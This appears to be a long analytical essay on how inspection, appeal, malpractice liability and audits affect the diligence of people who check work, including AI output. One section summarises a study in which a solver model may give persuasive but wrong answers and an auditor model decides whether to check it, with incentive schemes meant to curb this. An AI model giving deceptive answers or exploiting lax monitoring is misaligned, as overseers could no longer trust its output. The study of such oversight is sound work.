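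The only stable combination is for the reviewer to inspect 10% of drafts and the overseer to be careless with 25%. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone. If the reviewer inspected every draft, the overseer would check every draft, and the inspections would be wasted. Once the reviewer stopped inspecting, the overseer would stop checking, and inspections would be worthwhile again.

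If the penalty doubles to 2,000, overseers at first check everything, because the expected penalty has risen to 200. Reviewers then find nothing and inspect less. At the new equilibrium, they inspect 5% of the time, which brings the expected penalty back to 100. Carelessness is still 25%, because the reviewers' payoffs have not changed. Tsebelis (1990) applied this kind of reasoning to criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

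| Change | Drafts inspected | Drafts left unchecked by the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Penalty doubled to 2,000 | 5% | 25% |
| Cost of checking halved to 50 | 5% | 25% |
| Cost of inspecting halved to 25 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Reviewer's gain from a catch doubled to 400 | 10% | 12.5% |

A tool that made checking easier for overseers would reduce carelessness no more than a bigger penalty would. Carelessness falls only if inspection becomes easier or more rewarding for the reviewer. Doubling the penalty even makes correction worse, because the reviewer then catches only 1.25% of all drafts as unchecked, down from 2.5% (a tenth of 25%).

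### Committing to an inspection rate

The paradox depends on the reviewer being free to cut back on inspections. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, point out that it disappears if the reviewer commits to an inspection rate first. Suppose the reviewer announces that it will inspect 8% of drafts regardless of the penalty, and everyone believes it. With a penalty of 1,000, a careless overseer loses 80 on average, so no overseer checks. With a penalty of 2,000, the average loss is 160, and every overseer checks. Committing to inspect 12% of drafts would have the same effect without a higher penalty. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this kind of commitment "leadership".

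The promise to inspect is hard to keep. At 12%, the reviewer spends an average of 6 per draft on inspections that never find anything, and anyone trying to save money will want to cut them. A law or a fixed budget can prevent this, but neither constrains an opposing lawyer who decides case by case. Commitment has another disadvantage if an inspection can also repair the harm. In Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, the better choice can be either to commit in advance, which influences how many people break the rules, or to wait and match enforcement to the violations that occur.

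Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add that even without commitment, the paradox holds only if people choose from a few separate options, such as checking or not checking, and only for fairly small changes. If the penalty in the example fell below 100, nobody would check at any inspection rate. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises the game using mainly British research on crime and concludes that harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than rewards for people who obey the law. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory to argue that the paradox disappears in finite populations. The paradox is therefore best treated as a warning about reviewers who can inspect less often, rather than as a general law about penalties.

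### An AI system and its auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training AI systems. One AI model, the solver, answers questions and may have learned in training to give persuasive but wrong answers. Another, the auditor, decides whether to trigger a fuller review. Each audit lowers the auditor's payoff, and catching a bad answer raises it. With the numbers used above, the paper's formula gives the same equilibrium, in which the solver behaves well 75% of the time and the auditor audits 10% of answers.

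The formula also allows for a loss each time the auditor challenges a good answer. If that loss were 50, misbehaviour would rise from 25% to 40%. A human reviewer may well face a similar loss, since wrongly accusing a colleague of carelessness is unpleasant.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty for the solver can weaken the auditor's incentive to check the solver's work. They also point out that two AI models learning from each other will not necessarily settle at the equilibrium. They propose changing the rewards throughout training. In their experiment, two copies of a small coding model played the solver and the auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to, and the auditor wrote a test intended to expose a bug or declined to. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well.

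The share of responses that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed at about 60% under two fixed reward schemes. On a separate set of programming problems, the share was 57%, compared with 84% under one of the fixed schemes, but the solver also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run. The experiment also compared whole reward schemes, so it does not show the effect of a larger penalty alone.

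Agarwal and colleagues also propose a version with a fixed inspection rate. A judge, who could be human, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a fixed share of the rest, chosen at random after the auditor has decided. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both the solver and the auditor can be penalized, so the auditor can no longer avoid penalties by never flagging anything. The penalties must still be large enough to outweigh what the solver gains from a wrong answer, and the judge must be reasonably accurate.

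### When a person checks AI output

A human overseer, like that auditor, has less reason to check as the AI system improves. But the AI system usually does not adjust its behaviour to how often the overseer checks, so the strategic game is between the overseer and whoever might challenge the work later.

That challenger can usually see errors but not skipped checks, so its incentive to look depends on how often the AI system errs as well as how often overseers skip checks. Suppose an opposing lawyer can look up a brief's citations at a cost of 2 and gains 200 from finding a fake one. If the AI system invents a citation in 10% of briefs, looking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of briefs go unchecked. If the AI system improves and invents one in only 2% of briefs, that threshold rises to 50%. As long as the penalty is large enough for overseers to care, these thresholds are also the shares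 of briefs that go unchecked in equilibrium. In both cases, 1% of briefs reach the court with a fake citation, because reduced checking cancels out the improvement in the AI system. Lijo's model of a worker checking alone has the same feature, but here it arises because the opponent has less reason to look when the AI system improves.

Lawyers have little reason to rely on someone else to catch their fake citations, because the person who finds one is an opponent who may ask for sanctions. A court that routinely looked up every citation would also remove the strategic game between lawyer and opponent, because it would keep checking them all even as fakes became rarer.

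A judge who edits AI drafts fits Hübert's assumptions much better. The losing party can appeal, the judge probably cares about the result, and a reversal brings no fine. The judge might reasonably let a doubtful passage stand, expecting the losing party to object if it matters. However, Hübert's model assumes that the appeals process discovers the truth independently, which it might not do if everyone involved relied on similar AI systems.

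Arbitrators can rely less on later review, because courts in most legal systems will not correct their ordinary mistakes. In some settings, such as benefit claims, only one party can appeal. If the applicant is unlikely to do so, the official has little to fear from approving an AI system's refusal without reading the file.

In all four mechanisms, people respond to incentives they understand. The inspection game also assumes that overseers know roughly how often reviewers check their work, but a lawyer or doctor who has never faced a complaint may have almost no idea. None of the models describes automation bias. A radiologist with this bias can believe they have read the whole scan. They have not decided to rely on a later reviewer or to gamble on avoiding inspection, so changing the odds of a challenge may not change how they read the next scan.

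## Court records on how trial judges respond to appeal and reversal

The models differ on whether judges work harder when they expect an appeal. Courts have heard appeals for centuries and keep records of them, so it should be possible to check. But most research on those records concerns how judges rule. Berlemann and Christmann (2014), in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, studied how much work judges put in, and knew of no earlier study that had tested whether the chance of an appeal affects it.

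### Longer judgments where an appeal is likely

Berlemann and Christmann studied 2,360 civil cases that a Hamburg trial court completed in 2009. Most ended without a judgment. Judges sitting alone decided 580 cases, 377 of which could be appealed. Parties appealed 139 of these (37%). The higher court dismissed 58% of the appeals and reversed the trial judge in fewer than one in ten. Most of the others ended in a settlement or a withdrawal.

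A poor judgment may itself provoke an appeal, so comparing the 139 judgments with the other 238 would not show whether judges respond to the threat. The study therefore has two steps, the first of which predicts the chance of an appeal from things the judge could not control. Appeals were more likely if the defendant had a lawyer and if the parties had sent the court many pages of correspondence. They were less likely in traffic cases and when the judge was a woman. The amount of money at stake made no clear difference.

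Some of these effects are large. For a contract dispute with an average amount of correspondence and a male judge, the coefficients imply about a 19% chance of appeal if the defendant has no lawyer and 52% if they do. A judge could probably estimate the chance of appeal fairly well before starting to write.

The second step compares the predicted chance of appeal with several measures of the judge's effort. Difficult cases need more work whether or not anyone appeals, so Berlemann and Christmann control for difficulty using the length of the judgment's summary of the facts. This is a rough measure of complexity because German procedure requires judges to set out each side's claims in that summary.

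| Measure of effort | Average | Change when the chance of appeal is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 819 words | 73 more words |
| Earlier decisions cited | 1.6 | 0.3 more |
| Legal provisions cited | 9.2 | 0.5 more |
| Length of proceedings | 7.3 months | 0.8 months longer |
| Academic works cited | 0.7 | no clear change |
| The order itself | 80 words | no clear change |

The order is largely standard wording, so its length could hardly vary with effort. The other results are mostly in the same direction, and 73 more words makes the reasoning about 9% longer.

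It is much less certain that the threat of appeal produced those words. The prediction of appeals relies partly on how much the parties wrote, and parties write more in complicated cases. In a footnote, Berlemann and Christmann report that correspondence no longer clearly predicts appeals once they account for the length of the factual summary. This suggests that cases with more correspondence are appealed more often at least partly because they are complicated. If the summary's length measures complexity only roughly, some of the judges' apparent response to the threat of appeal is a response to complexity.

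The other predictors have similar problems. A defendant's lawyer raises arguments that the judgment must answer. Traffic cases often include an expert's assessment, which may leave less law to discuss. Exchanging more letters takes more months. Controlling for the field of law barely changes the results, but it helps only with the traffic cases. The results could also be biased in the opposite direction. The judge writes the factual summary, so a more careful judge may write a longer one, and holding its length constant would then hide some of the extra care.

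Another reason for doubt is that the added risk of reversal was small. Fewer than one appeal in ten succeeded, so a 10-percentage-point higher chance of appeal raised the chance of reversal by less than one point. It would be a little surprising if that alone led a busy judge to write 9% more. Perhaps judges dislike being appealed even when they are upheld, or perhaps case complexity explains much of the difference.

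Even if the effect on length is real, it might not reflect a change in diligence. A judge who expects an appeal can add paragraphs to defend a conclusion without going back to the evidence. Word counts were a tolerable proxy for work in 2009, when a person had to write each judgment, but a judge who edits an AI draft may be able to produce a longer judgment with no extra effort.

The 2014 paper concludes that judges work more when an appeal is likely, while the version that Berlemann and Christmann published in 2016 emphasises that they work less when an appeal is unlikely. Both descriptions fit the same pattern. Every judge in the sample worked under a system of appeals, so the data cannot show whether the system increased total care or only redistributed it. Berlemann and Christmann think judges redistributed it, from cases they expected would not be appealed to equally complex ones they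 expected would be. On that reading, a defendant without a lawyer gets less of the judge's attention, much as Hübert's model would predict for a judge who worries about reversal.

### Decisions after a reversal

*Feedback and Learning* (Bhuller and Sigstad, 2025) links trial court decisions in Norwegian criminal cases to reversals in the appeals courts. Norway assigns these cases at random, first to trial judges and then, if there is an appeal, to appeal panels. Random assignment makes it much less likely that differences between the cases explain the results, though a study that compares different cases can never rule this out entirely.

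The second assignment is the important one because a plain before-and-after comparison cannot show whether a reversal changed how a judge sentences. Suppose a judge sends unusually many people to prison one spring, an appeals court reverses one of the sentences, and by autumn the judge has become milder. The reversal may have caused the change, or the judge may have returned to normal after a harsh spell.

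Some appeal panels, however, reverse more readily than others. Two trial judges may impose the same sentence on similar defendants, but one appeal goes to a panel that often reverses and the other to a panel that seldom does. The first judge is more likely to be reversed, for a reason unrelated to the quality of the judgment. If judges whose cases go to panels that reverse often later sentence differently from other judges, the reversals are the likely cause. In statistical terms, the panel's tendency to reverse is an instrumental variable. The method assumes that this tendency affects the trial judge's later sentences only through the reversal.

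Bhuller and Sigstad find that after a reversal of a sentence, trial judges shift their use of prison in later cases in the direction of the reversal. For example, a judge whose prison sentence the panel replaces with a milder one sends fewer people to prison afterwards. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Hamburg study.

Why judges respond matters for the design of any threat. They might be learning what the law requires, or at least what the appeals court thinks it requires. Or they might be trying to avoid the embarrassment of another reversal. Bhuller and Sigstad compare the judges' responses with a model of Bayesian learning, in which people revise a belief according to the strength of the new evidence and how much evidence they already had.

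Suppose a judge believes that the appeals court would approve of prison in 70% of cases of a certain kind. Under the model, if this belief rests on the equivalent of nine earlier cases, one reversal in favour of a milder sentence should lower the estimate to 63%. If it rests on the equivalent of 99 cases, the same reversal should lower the estimate only to 69.3%. A reversal should also change the estimate more when it is a clearer signal, as it might be from a panel that rarely reverses anyone.

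The Norwegian judges partly fit this pattern. Those who had weaker prior beliefs or received stronger signals responded more. But judges also moved further than Bayes' rule would justify, as if the first judge in the example had dropped to 50%. The excess could come from a dislike of being overturned or from the common habit of giving too much weight to a vivid recent event. Either way, judges seem to respond partly to bad luck, because the effect is estimated from reversals that depended on which panel happened to hear the case.

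Bhuller and Sigstad observe that judges moved towards the appeals court's view after a reversal. This does not mean that the judges became more careful, because they could make that change without spending more time on the evidence. A judge who started to read files more closely would presumably find some defendants who deserved prison and others who did not, so the direction of the last reversal would not predict the direction of the change, unless the earlier carelessness had leaned one way. The move may well be an improvement, since judges have plenty of room to differ over sentences and pulling them towards a common standard has some value. Lighthouse Reports found, for example, that older Norwegian judges hand out significantly longer prison terms than younger ones.

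The same response would be less welcome from someone who oversees an AI system. If an official accepted the system's recommendation to refuse a benefit and a tribunal overturned the decision, the official might reject the next several recommendations to refuse without opening the files. Fewer people would be wrongly refused the benefit, but more would wrongly receive it.

### Reputation, promotion and workload

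Judges have practical reasons to dislike being reversed. Sen (2015) notes in *Is Justice Really Blind?* that a case sent back adds to a judge's work without reducing the number of new cases. Reversal is less certain to harm a judge's career, since a judge who takes bold positions may be reversed often and admired for it.

*The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (2026) provides some direct evidence on promotion, finding that US trial judges with lower reversal rates were more likely to rise to a higher court. The study also uses the random assignment of appeals, much as the Norwegian one does. Reversals that reflected the judge's own errors appeared to hurt the chance of promotion, while those that came from drawing a severe panel did not. If presidents and their advisers can tell the difference, a judge's career reflects the quality of their work more closely than their raw reversal rate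 does. However, panel severity is a weak instrument, explaining too little of the variation in reversal rates to settle the matter.

Judges appear to weigh the prospect of reversal against their workload. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2012), in *What Do Federal District Judges Want?*, studied US federal trial judges in 2001 and 2002. In regions where the appeals judges were politically alike, trial judges could predict fairly well which opinions would be upheld. They published more opinions and had more of them upheld. Where the appeals judges were politically mixed, trial judges could not predict which kind of panel would review their opinions, and they published fewer but higher-quality ones.

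That second result, higher average quality, could mean that judges worked harder on each published opinion. It could also mean that they published only their best opinions and let the rest go unnoticed, since judges choose which ones to publish. The first explanation would be encouraging for anyone who wants overseers to be careful, because when they can't easily guess what a reviewer wants, their safest course may be to do good work. Choi and colleagues think the judges were trying to limit their work while protecting their reputations and chances of promotion, which is consistent with both explanations.

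If workload matters that much, reducing it should affect diligence even if the threat of appeal stays the same. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) tests this using a change in Israel's courts. In 2012 the authorities appointed six senior registrars, who can decide smaller civil cases, to two of the six magistrates' court districts to try out evening hearings. They chose the two districts for the location of their court buildings. Each civil judge's caseload fell by about 14% in those districts and stayed almost constant in the other four.

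Engel and Weinshall examined a random sample of 2,085 small claims from before and after the change. They compared how outcomes shifted in the two districts with how they shifted elsewhere, excluding cases that the new registrars decided. Judges in the two districts became more likely to hear witnesses and to decide a case on its merits, and less likely to dispose of it by summary judgment. They also wrote more elaborate opinions. If they had mainly wanted leisure, they would have gone home earlier instead. Nobody had told them that anyone would use the programme to measure effort, so they had no particular reason to try to appear more diligent.

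The threat of appeal can hardly explain why judges with more time decided more cases on the merits and gave written reasons more often. Only two cases in the whole sample led to an appeal, and the national appeal rate for small claims was between 1.1% and 1.5% a year. Engel and Weinshall also point out that deciding a case on the merits and giving written reasons increase the risk of being overturned.

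It is harder to say whether their decisions became more accurate. Plaintiffs were at least 18 percent more likely to win in full, and recovered at least an additional 13 percent of what they had claimed. Hurried judges may have been rejecting good claims, or judges with time to listen may become too sympathetic to whoever brought the case. The sample had two appeals, too few for reversals to help show which explanation is right. Small claims are also unusually simple, and the parties almost never have lawyers.

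Still, this is the best evidence here that judges changed what they did before deciding, and the change came from giving them time. An employer who uses an AI system to double each overseer's caseload may therefore undo whatever the threat of later challenge achieves.

Workload affects reviewers as well. Engel and Weinshall cite research in which courts under time pressure deferred more to the original decision-maker, so people were less likely to win appeals and challenges to official decisions. The threat of appeal therefore weakens as appeals courts get busier. If AI makes appeals much cheaper to write, more people may appeal, but each appeal could receive less attention.

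### Sentencing guidelines and the safe decision

Changes in the standard of review also help show how judges respond to closer scrutiny by a higher court. US federal trial judges once had almost unlimited discretion over criminal sentences, as Epstein, Landes and Posner recount in *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013). Guidelines later set a recommended range for each case. In 1996 the Supreme Court told appeals courts to defer to trial judges who departed from the range. In 2003 Congress required appeals courts to consider departures afresh instead. In 2005 the Supreme Court removed that requirement and made the guidelines advisory.

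Judges went below the recommended range less often under the strict rule of 2003 and more often after 2005. The second change is hard to interpret because the court loosened the guidelines and the review of departures at the same time. Both changes fit the idea that judges pay attention to how closely someone will check a departure.

Staying within the guideline range takes less work than justifying a sentence outside it. Engel and Weinshall cite studies of US federal judges in which those with heavy caseloads were more likely to follow the guidelines and less likely to go below them, although a study of Pennsylvania judges found no clear link between caseload and sentences. So a judge who fears reversal and a judge who is short of time may both accept the recommended sentence. Strict review of departures makes sentences more uniform, but it gives judges no additional reason to ask whether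 a particular defendant is an exception.

AI recommendations could work the same way. If courts or employers demand an explanation only from overseers who reject a recommendation, approving it becomes the quickest and safest choice. Requiring overseers to justify some approvals too, perhaps chosen at random, would remove part of that advantage.

### Reversal as a measure of carelessness

Reversal rates measure trial judges' carelessness only imperfectly, because a reversal depends on who reviews the decision as well as on the decision itself.

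The clearest figures come from Cohen and Dehejia's *Judges Judging Judges* (2024, revised March 2026), which analysed more than 400,000 US federal appeals from 1985 to 2020. Three judges, assigned almost at random, normally hear each appeal. Cohen and Dehejia classified judges by the party of the president who nominated them and estimated how often different panels reversed different trial judges. The rates below are for published decisions after 2000, which tend to involve new or important legal questions, so they are not typical of all appeals.

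| Appeal panel | Republican-nominated trial judge reversed | Democratic-nominated trial judge reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican nominees | 39% | about 40% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | about 41% | about 41% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | about 44% | 43% |
| Three Democratic nominees | about 48% | about 46% |

The panel's politics substantially affect how often trial judges are reversed. A trial judge nominated by a Republican faces a reversal rate about nine percentage points higher before three Democratic nominees than before three Republican ones, and has no control over which panel hears the case. Favouritism towards trial judges of the same party has a smaller effect. All-Democratic panels reverse Republican nominees about 1.6 points more often than Democratic ones, and all-Republican panels reverse Democratic nominees about 1.3 points more often than Republican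 ones.

These smaller gaps deserve some caution. In the 2024 version, Cohen and Dehejia reported gaps of 6.9 and 3.6 points in precedent-setting cases. The revision's estimates are much lower, and it analyses the decisions to reverse and to publish together because the same panel makes both. The favouritism is also strongest in ideological disputes, which suggests that shared views of the law matter more than party loyalty.

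Race is associated with a larger difference. Sen compared about 1,500 federal trial judges, using cases decided between 2000 and 2012, and found that appeals courts were up to 10 percentage points more likely to overturn Black judges than similar white judges. The comparison accounted for party, experience, education, the panel's composition and the American Bar Association's ratings of the judges' qualifications. If appeals courts had overturned Black judges at the same rate as white judges, about 2,800 more decisions by Black judges would have stood over those years.

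Sen looked for explanations other than bias. The gap was about the same before conservative and liberal panels, although conservative panels should have reversed Black judges especially often if those judges were simply more liberal. The gap also did not come only from civil rights and affirmative action cases, where earlier research had found that Black judges vote differently. Sen concludes that several causes probably contribute, possibly including implicit bias among appeals judges. Epstein, Landes and Posner, however, found no relationship between a trial judge's minority status and reversal. If Sen is right, ranking judges by their reversal rates would make some careful judges look careless because of their race.

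Reversal rates may also depend on personal ties and panel size. *Learning or Networking?*, a study of appeals in Taiwan, found that reversal rates fell when an appeal went to former colleagues of the trial judge. The colleagues might have been lenient, or the trial judge might have learned from them what they expected. Halberstam found that in American state courts, larger panels of high court judges reversed more often than smaller ones.

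Influences like these need not weaken a judge's incentive to be careful, but they make reversal rates a less reliable measure of care. Suppose appeals courts overturn 10% of a careful judge's appealed rulings and 20% of a careless judge's. If a bias raises both figures by 10 points, care still reduces the risk of reversal by 10 points, so the incentive is unchanged. But a careful judge who faces the bias now has the same 20% reversal rate as a careless judge who does not.

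In practice, the incentive to be careful is probably also a little weaker because judges have to learn from experience that care reduces reversals. A judge with 20 appeals a year would expect two reversals if careful and four if careless. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size, so a judge who took more care one year might see no fewer reversals. Errors that nobody appeals never enter the reversal rate, and in Hamburg nobody appealed 238 of the 377 appealable judgments.

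### Recording the work before the decision

The number of hearings and witnesses in a case, which Engel and Weinshall counted, is a better measure of a judge's diligence than reversal rates or the length of the judgment. Hearings and witnesses take up the judge's time and can bring out facts that are missing from the written filings. A judge can sit through a hearing without listening, but using software to draft a longer judgment doesn't add to the number of hearings.

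An obvious next study would combine these measures with the Norwegian method. Researchers could compare trial judges whose appeals went by chance to severe or tolerant panels, and check whether those who were reversed more often then held more hearings, called for more evidence or spent longer on each file. If only their sentences changed, the judges had learned what the appeals court prefers. If they also gathered more evidence in cases unlike the one that was reversed, the threat of reversal would seem to have made them more diligent.

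Unlike paper files, a court's electronic system could log which documents a judge opened before signing an AI draft. It could also keep the draft for comparison with the final judgment. These records would need careful interpretation. A judge might leave a draft unchanged because it was correct, or open a document without reading it. Judges who knew about the logging might also click through every page.

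Planting errors in the drafts would be a more direct test, but no court could reasonably do that to real litigants without a reliable way to remove the errors before judgment. A court also cannot easily suspend the right to appeal in half its cases to see whether judges become careless. Ordinary court records let researchers compare judges who face more review with judges who face less, but almost never with judges who face none.

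## Studies of malpractice suits, inspections and random audits

American military hospitals allow a comparison that court records do not, because their doctors treat some patients who can sue and others who cannot. Between 2003 and 2013, federal law barred active-duty service members from suing over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families and military retirees could sue over the same treatment, and any patient the military sent to a civilian hospital could sue over treatment there.

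Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine*, used this rule to estimate how the threat of a malpractice suit affects hospital care. They compared service members treated on base, who could not sue, with those treated off base, who could. Military and civilian hospitals also differ in other ways, so the study used the care of families and retirees, who could sue in both places, to measure those differences. Suppose care on base costs 8% less than civilian care for service members and 3% less for families and retirees. The other differences between hospitals would account for the 3%, and the remaining 5 percentage points would be the effect of immunity.

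The 8% and 3% are invented, but NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) also reports an estimate of about 5%. Doctors ordered 22% less diagnostic testing for patients who could not sue. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients fared worse on outcomes including deaths and readmissions.

They checked the result using the closures of 15 base hospitals, which pushed many service members into civilian hospitals, where they could sue. In the affected areas, service members' treatment became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to other patients'.

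The finding on health is less certain than the finding on spending. Only about 0.5% of the patients died within 90 days of admission, so if immunity raised deaths by a twentieth, the increase would be roughly two deaths per 10,000 admissions, which is hard to detect. Service members are also healthier than most people, so extra tests are less likely to find a problem. Military doctors often treat both patients who can sue and patients who can't. If they carry habits from one group to the other, the study understates the effect of the threat of a suit.

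### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a 2012 survey of American neurosurgeons, 72% of respondents reported ordering scans solely for this reason, and two-thirds reported ordering laboratory tests or consulting other doctors for the same reason. Such surveys rely on doctors' accounts of their own motives, and doctors who want weaker malpractice laws have a reason to blame lawsuits. However, the military study, which does not rely on self-reports, supports the survey's findings on testing.

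The extra tests can replace a doctor's own effort, even though testing looks like diligence. The survey gives the example of patients with back pain, who often get an MRI scan in case they have a problem that needs surgery. In the past, a surgeon might have taken a thorough history and examined the patient to decide whether a scan was necessary. Ordering the scan probably takes the surgeon less time, and it leaves better evidence for a trial.

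Extra tests can also do harm. If one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous condition and a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, it produces about 50 false alarms for every real case. Some of those 50 people will have further procedures, which carry their own risks.

Providing more care does seem to protect doctors from malpractice claims. A 2019 review, also called *Defensive Medicine*, describes a study in which doctors whose patients' hospital stays cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients' stays cost an average of $19,725. Perhaps the first group harmed fewer people, or perhaps patients and their lawyers are less inclined to sue a doctor who tried everything. The military results make the second explanation more plausible, since the extra care there brought no visible benefit.

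An overseer of AI could protect themselves in much the same way, by running every draft through a second AI tool and keeping the report. The file would look thorough even if nobody had read the draft.

However, the threat of a suit does not always lead to more treatment. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review funded by a hospital association, covers more than 100 findings. It includes another study by Frakes and Gruber, in which military doctors performed more caesarean sections on women who could not sue. Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten results in which the use of intensive delivery procedures fell when the threat of a suit weakened, ten in which it rose and 30 with no clear effect.

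### Stricter standards and smaller penalties

Many American states have capped the damages patients can win for pain and suffering. If fear of paying damages makes doctors more careful, care should get worse after a cap. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, examined hospital discharge records and found no evidence that care got worse.

They also studied changes in the standard courts use to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Some states had compared doctors with their local colleagues and then switched to a national standard. The quality of care appeared to improve where the new standard expected more of doctors, and there was no sign of decline where it expected less. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor, and included fewer injuries to mothers and fewer preventable complications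 in childbirth.

A cap on damages changes only the size of the penalty, while a new standard also changes what doctors have to do to avoid it. The improvement may have come as much from clearer expectations as from fear. That would help explain why care did not decline under laxer standards, since doctors who have learned a better way to treat patients have little reason to give it up. But states did not change their laws at random, and poorly performing areas may already have been catching up. Discharge records also cannot show whether doctors examined their patients more carefully.

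If the same holds for AI, a rule requiring lawyers to open every case they cite might achieve more than a bigger fine for failing to make a "reasonable inquiry".

Most other research on malpractice liability finds little effect on patients. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Results were more divided in obstetrics, where nine studies found no significant link and seven found limited evidence of one.

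However, Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable adverse events in hospitals became more common after states capped damages. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. Deterrence theory predicts this result, but the evidence comes from only five states that all acted at about the same time.

The many findings of no effect also do not prove that doctors ignore the threat of a lawsuit. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published alongside the review by Mello and colleagues, points out that doctors tend to know little about the law and do not respond much to real differences in their exposure to lawsuits. A study of subtle legal changes may therefore find no effect because the doctors never noticed them. Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021) make a similar point in *How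 do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, so they studied how emergency doctors in Florida responded to being accused of malpractice.

Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, found that doctors in China became more defensive after a lawsuit against their hospital. They reacted about as much when the hospital won as when it lost, and far more strongly to a nonfatal violent assault on a colleague. A model based on expected penalties would predict neither result. Fang and colleagues conclude that fear matters more than money, and that it soon wears off. A well-publicised sanction might well make other lawyers nervous about AI for a few weeks and then stop affecting them.

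### Inspections of auditors

An accountant who audits a company does a job rather like an AI overseer's. Somebody else has prepared the accounts, which are usually acceptable, and the auditor must look for the exceptions and then sign. In the United States, auditors of many listed companies must also give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. If they find a serious weakness, they must issue an adverse opinion.

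Since the early 2000s, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator, has inspected a selection of audits at each firm without needing an injured investor to complain first. Its inspectors check the auditor's files to see whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support the opinion.

In 2005, 10.0% of the four biggest audit firms' opinions on companies' internal controls were adverse, but by 2010 the share had fallen to 1.9%. Companies might have improved, but regulators suspected that auditors had stopped looking properly. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on this part of the audit. By 2013 they were finding faults with it in about a third of the biggest firms' audits they inspected, up from 4% in 2010.

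DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, used 13,933 audit opinions to track how each audit firm's opinions changed after more and less critical inspection reports, allowing for trends that affected all firms. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a mild report, with faults in about 3% of inspected audits, and 5.2% after a harsh one, with faults in about 39%.

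Several details suggest that these auditors did more work, rather than just issuing more adverse opinions out of anxiety. Inspectors found inadequate testing in 17% of the audits they examined, and an inadequate assessment of a known weakness in only 2%. They never criticised a firm for reaching the wrong opinion, so changing opinions would not have satisfied them. Criticism of other parts of an audit had no clear effect on opinions about internal controls. After harsh reports, auditors also issued more adverse opinions to companies that deserved them, as shown by later corrections to their accounts. Audit fees also rose, as expected if auditors were working more hours.

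This evidence is all indirect. Fees measure what the client paid, not what the auditor did, and the increase was clear only among the eight largest firms. The PCAOB chooses the audits that look riskiest, so its reports may not reflect a firm's ordinary work. It also inspects every American firm that audits listed companies, so there are no uninspected firms to compare them with.

The improvement was also modest. In 2013, the four biggest firms gave adverse opinions to 9.0% of the clients whose accounts later turned out to be materially wrong, up from 3.8% in 2010. They still gave clean opinions to about nine out of ten of these clients.

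Some foreign governments have refused to let in inspectors from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, which leaves a comparison group of auditors who cannot be inspected. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in internal controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The possibility of an inspection therefore seems to improve auditing, though countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect it.

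Inspections work less well when people can predict them. The largest American audit firms also inspect their own work, and Aobdia and Petacchi found in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* that partners could predict when an inspection would happen and which of their audits the firm would choose. Their teams concentrated on those audits. In a later version of the research, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, teams with a good rating returned to their earlier level of effort, while those with a bad rating worked harder on the same client's later audits.

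A firm that always reviews its lawyers' largest cases could expect the same response. Choosing cases at random after the lawyer has signed would prevent it.

### Audits of Indonesian roads

The PCAOB studies compare firms that were never assigned to different treatments. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, officials told the villages before construction began that an audit was certain.

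Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Olken used these figures and surveys of prices and wages to estimate each road's cost, then compared it with the amount village officials claimed to have spent. About 28% of the money was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected one.

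That is a large reduction, but two-thirds as much money still went missing when an audit was certain. An audit does not guarantee punishment, and much of what the auditors reported was faulty paperwork. More of the officials' relatives also got jobs on the projects that faced an audit, which gave officials another way to benefit.

Olken also tested something closer to a system of complaints. Some villages distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials explained their spending, and some also gave out anonymous comment forms. On average, these measures did little to reduce the missing money. Shavell's theory relies on informed parties, and villagers are not always informed. They know whether they received their wages, but they cannot easily see that a road contains too little gravel. Each villager can also leave it to somebody else to complain.

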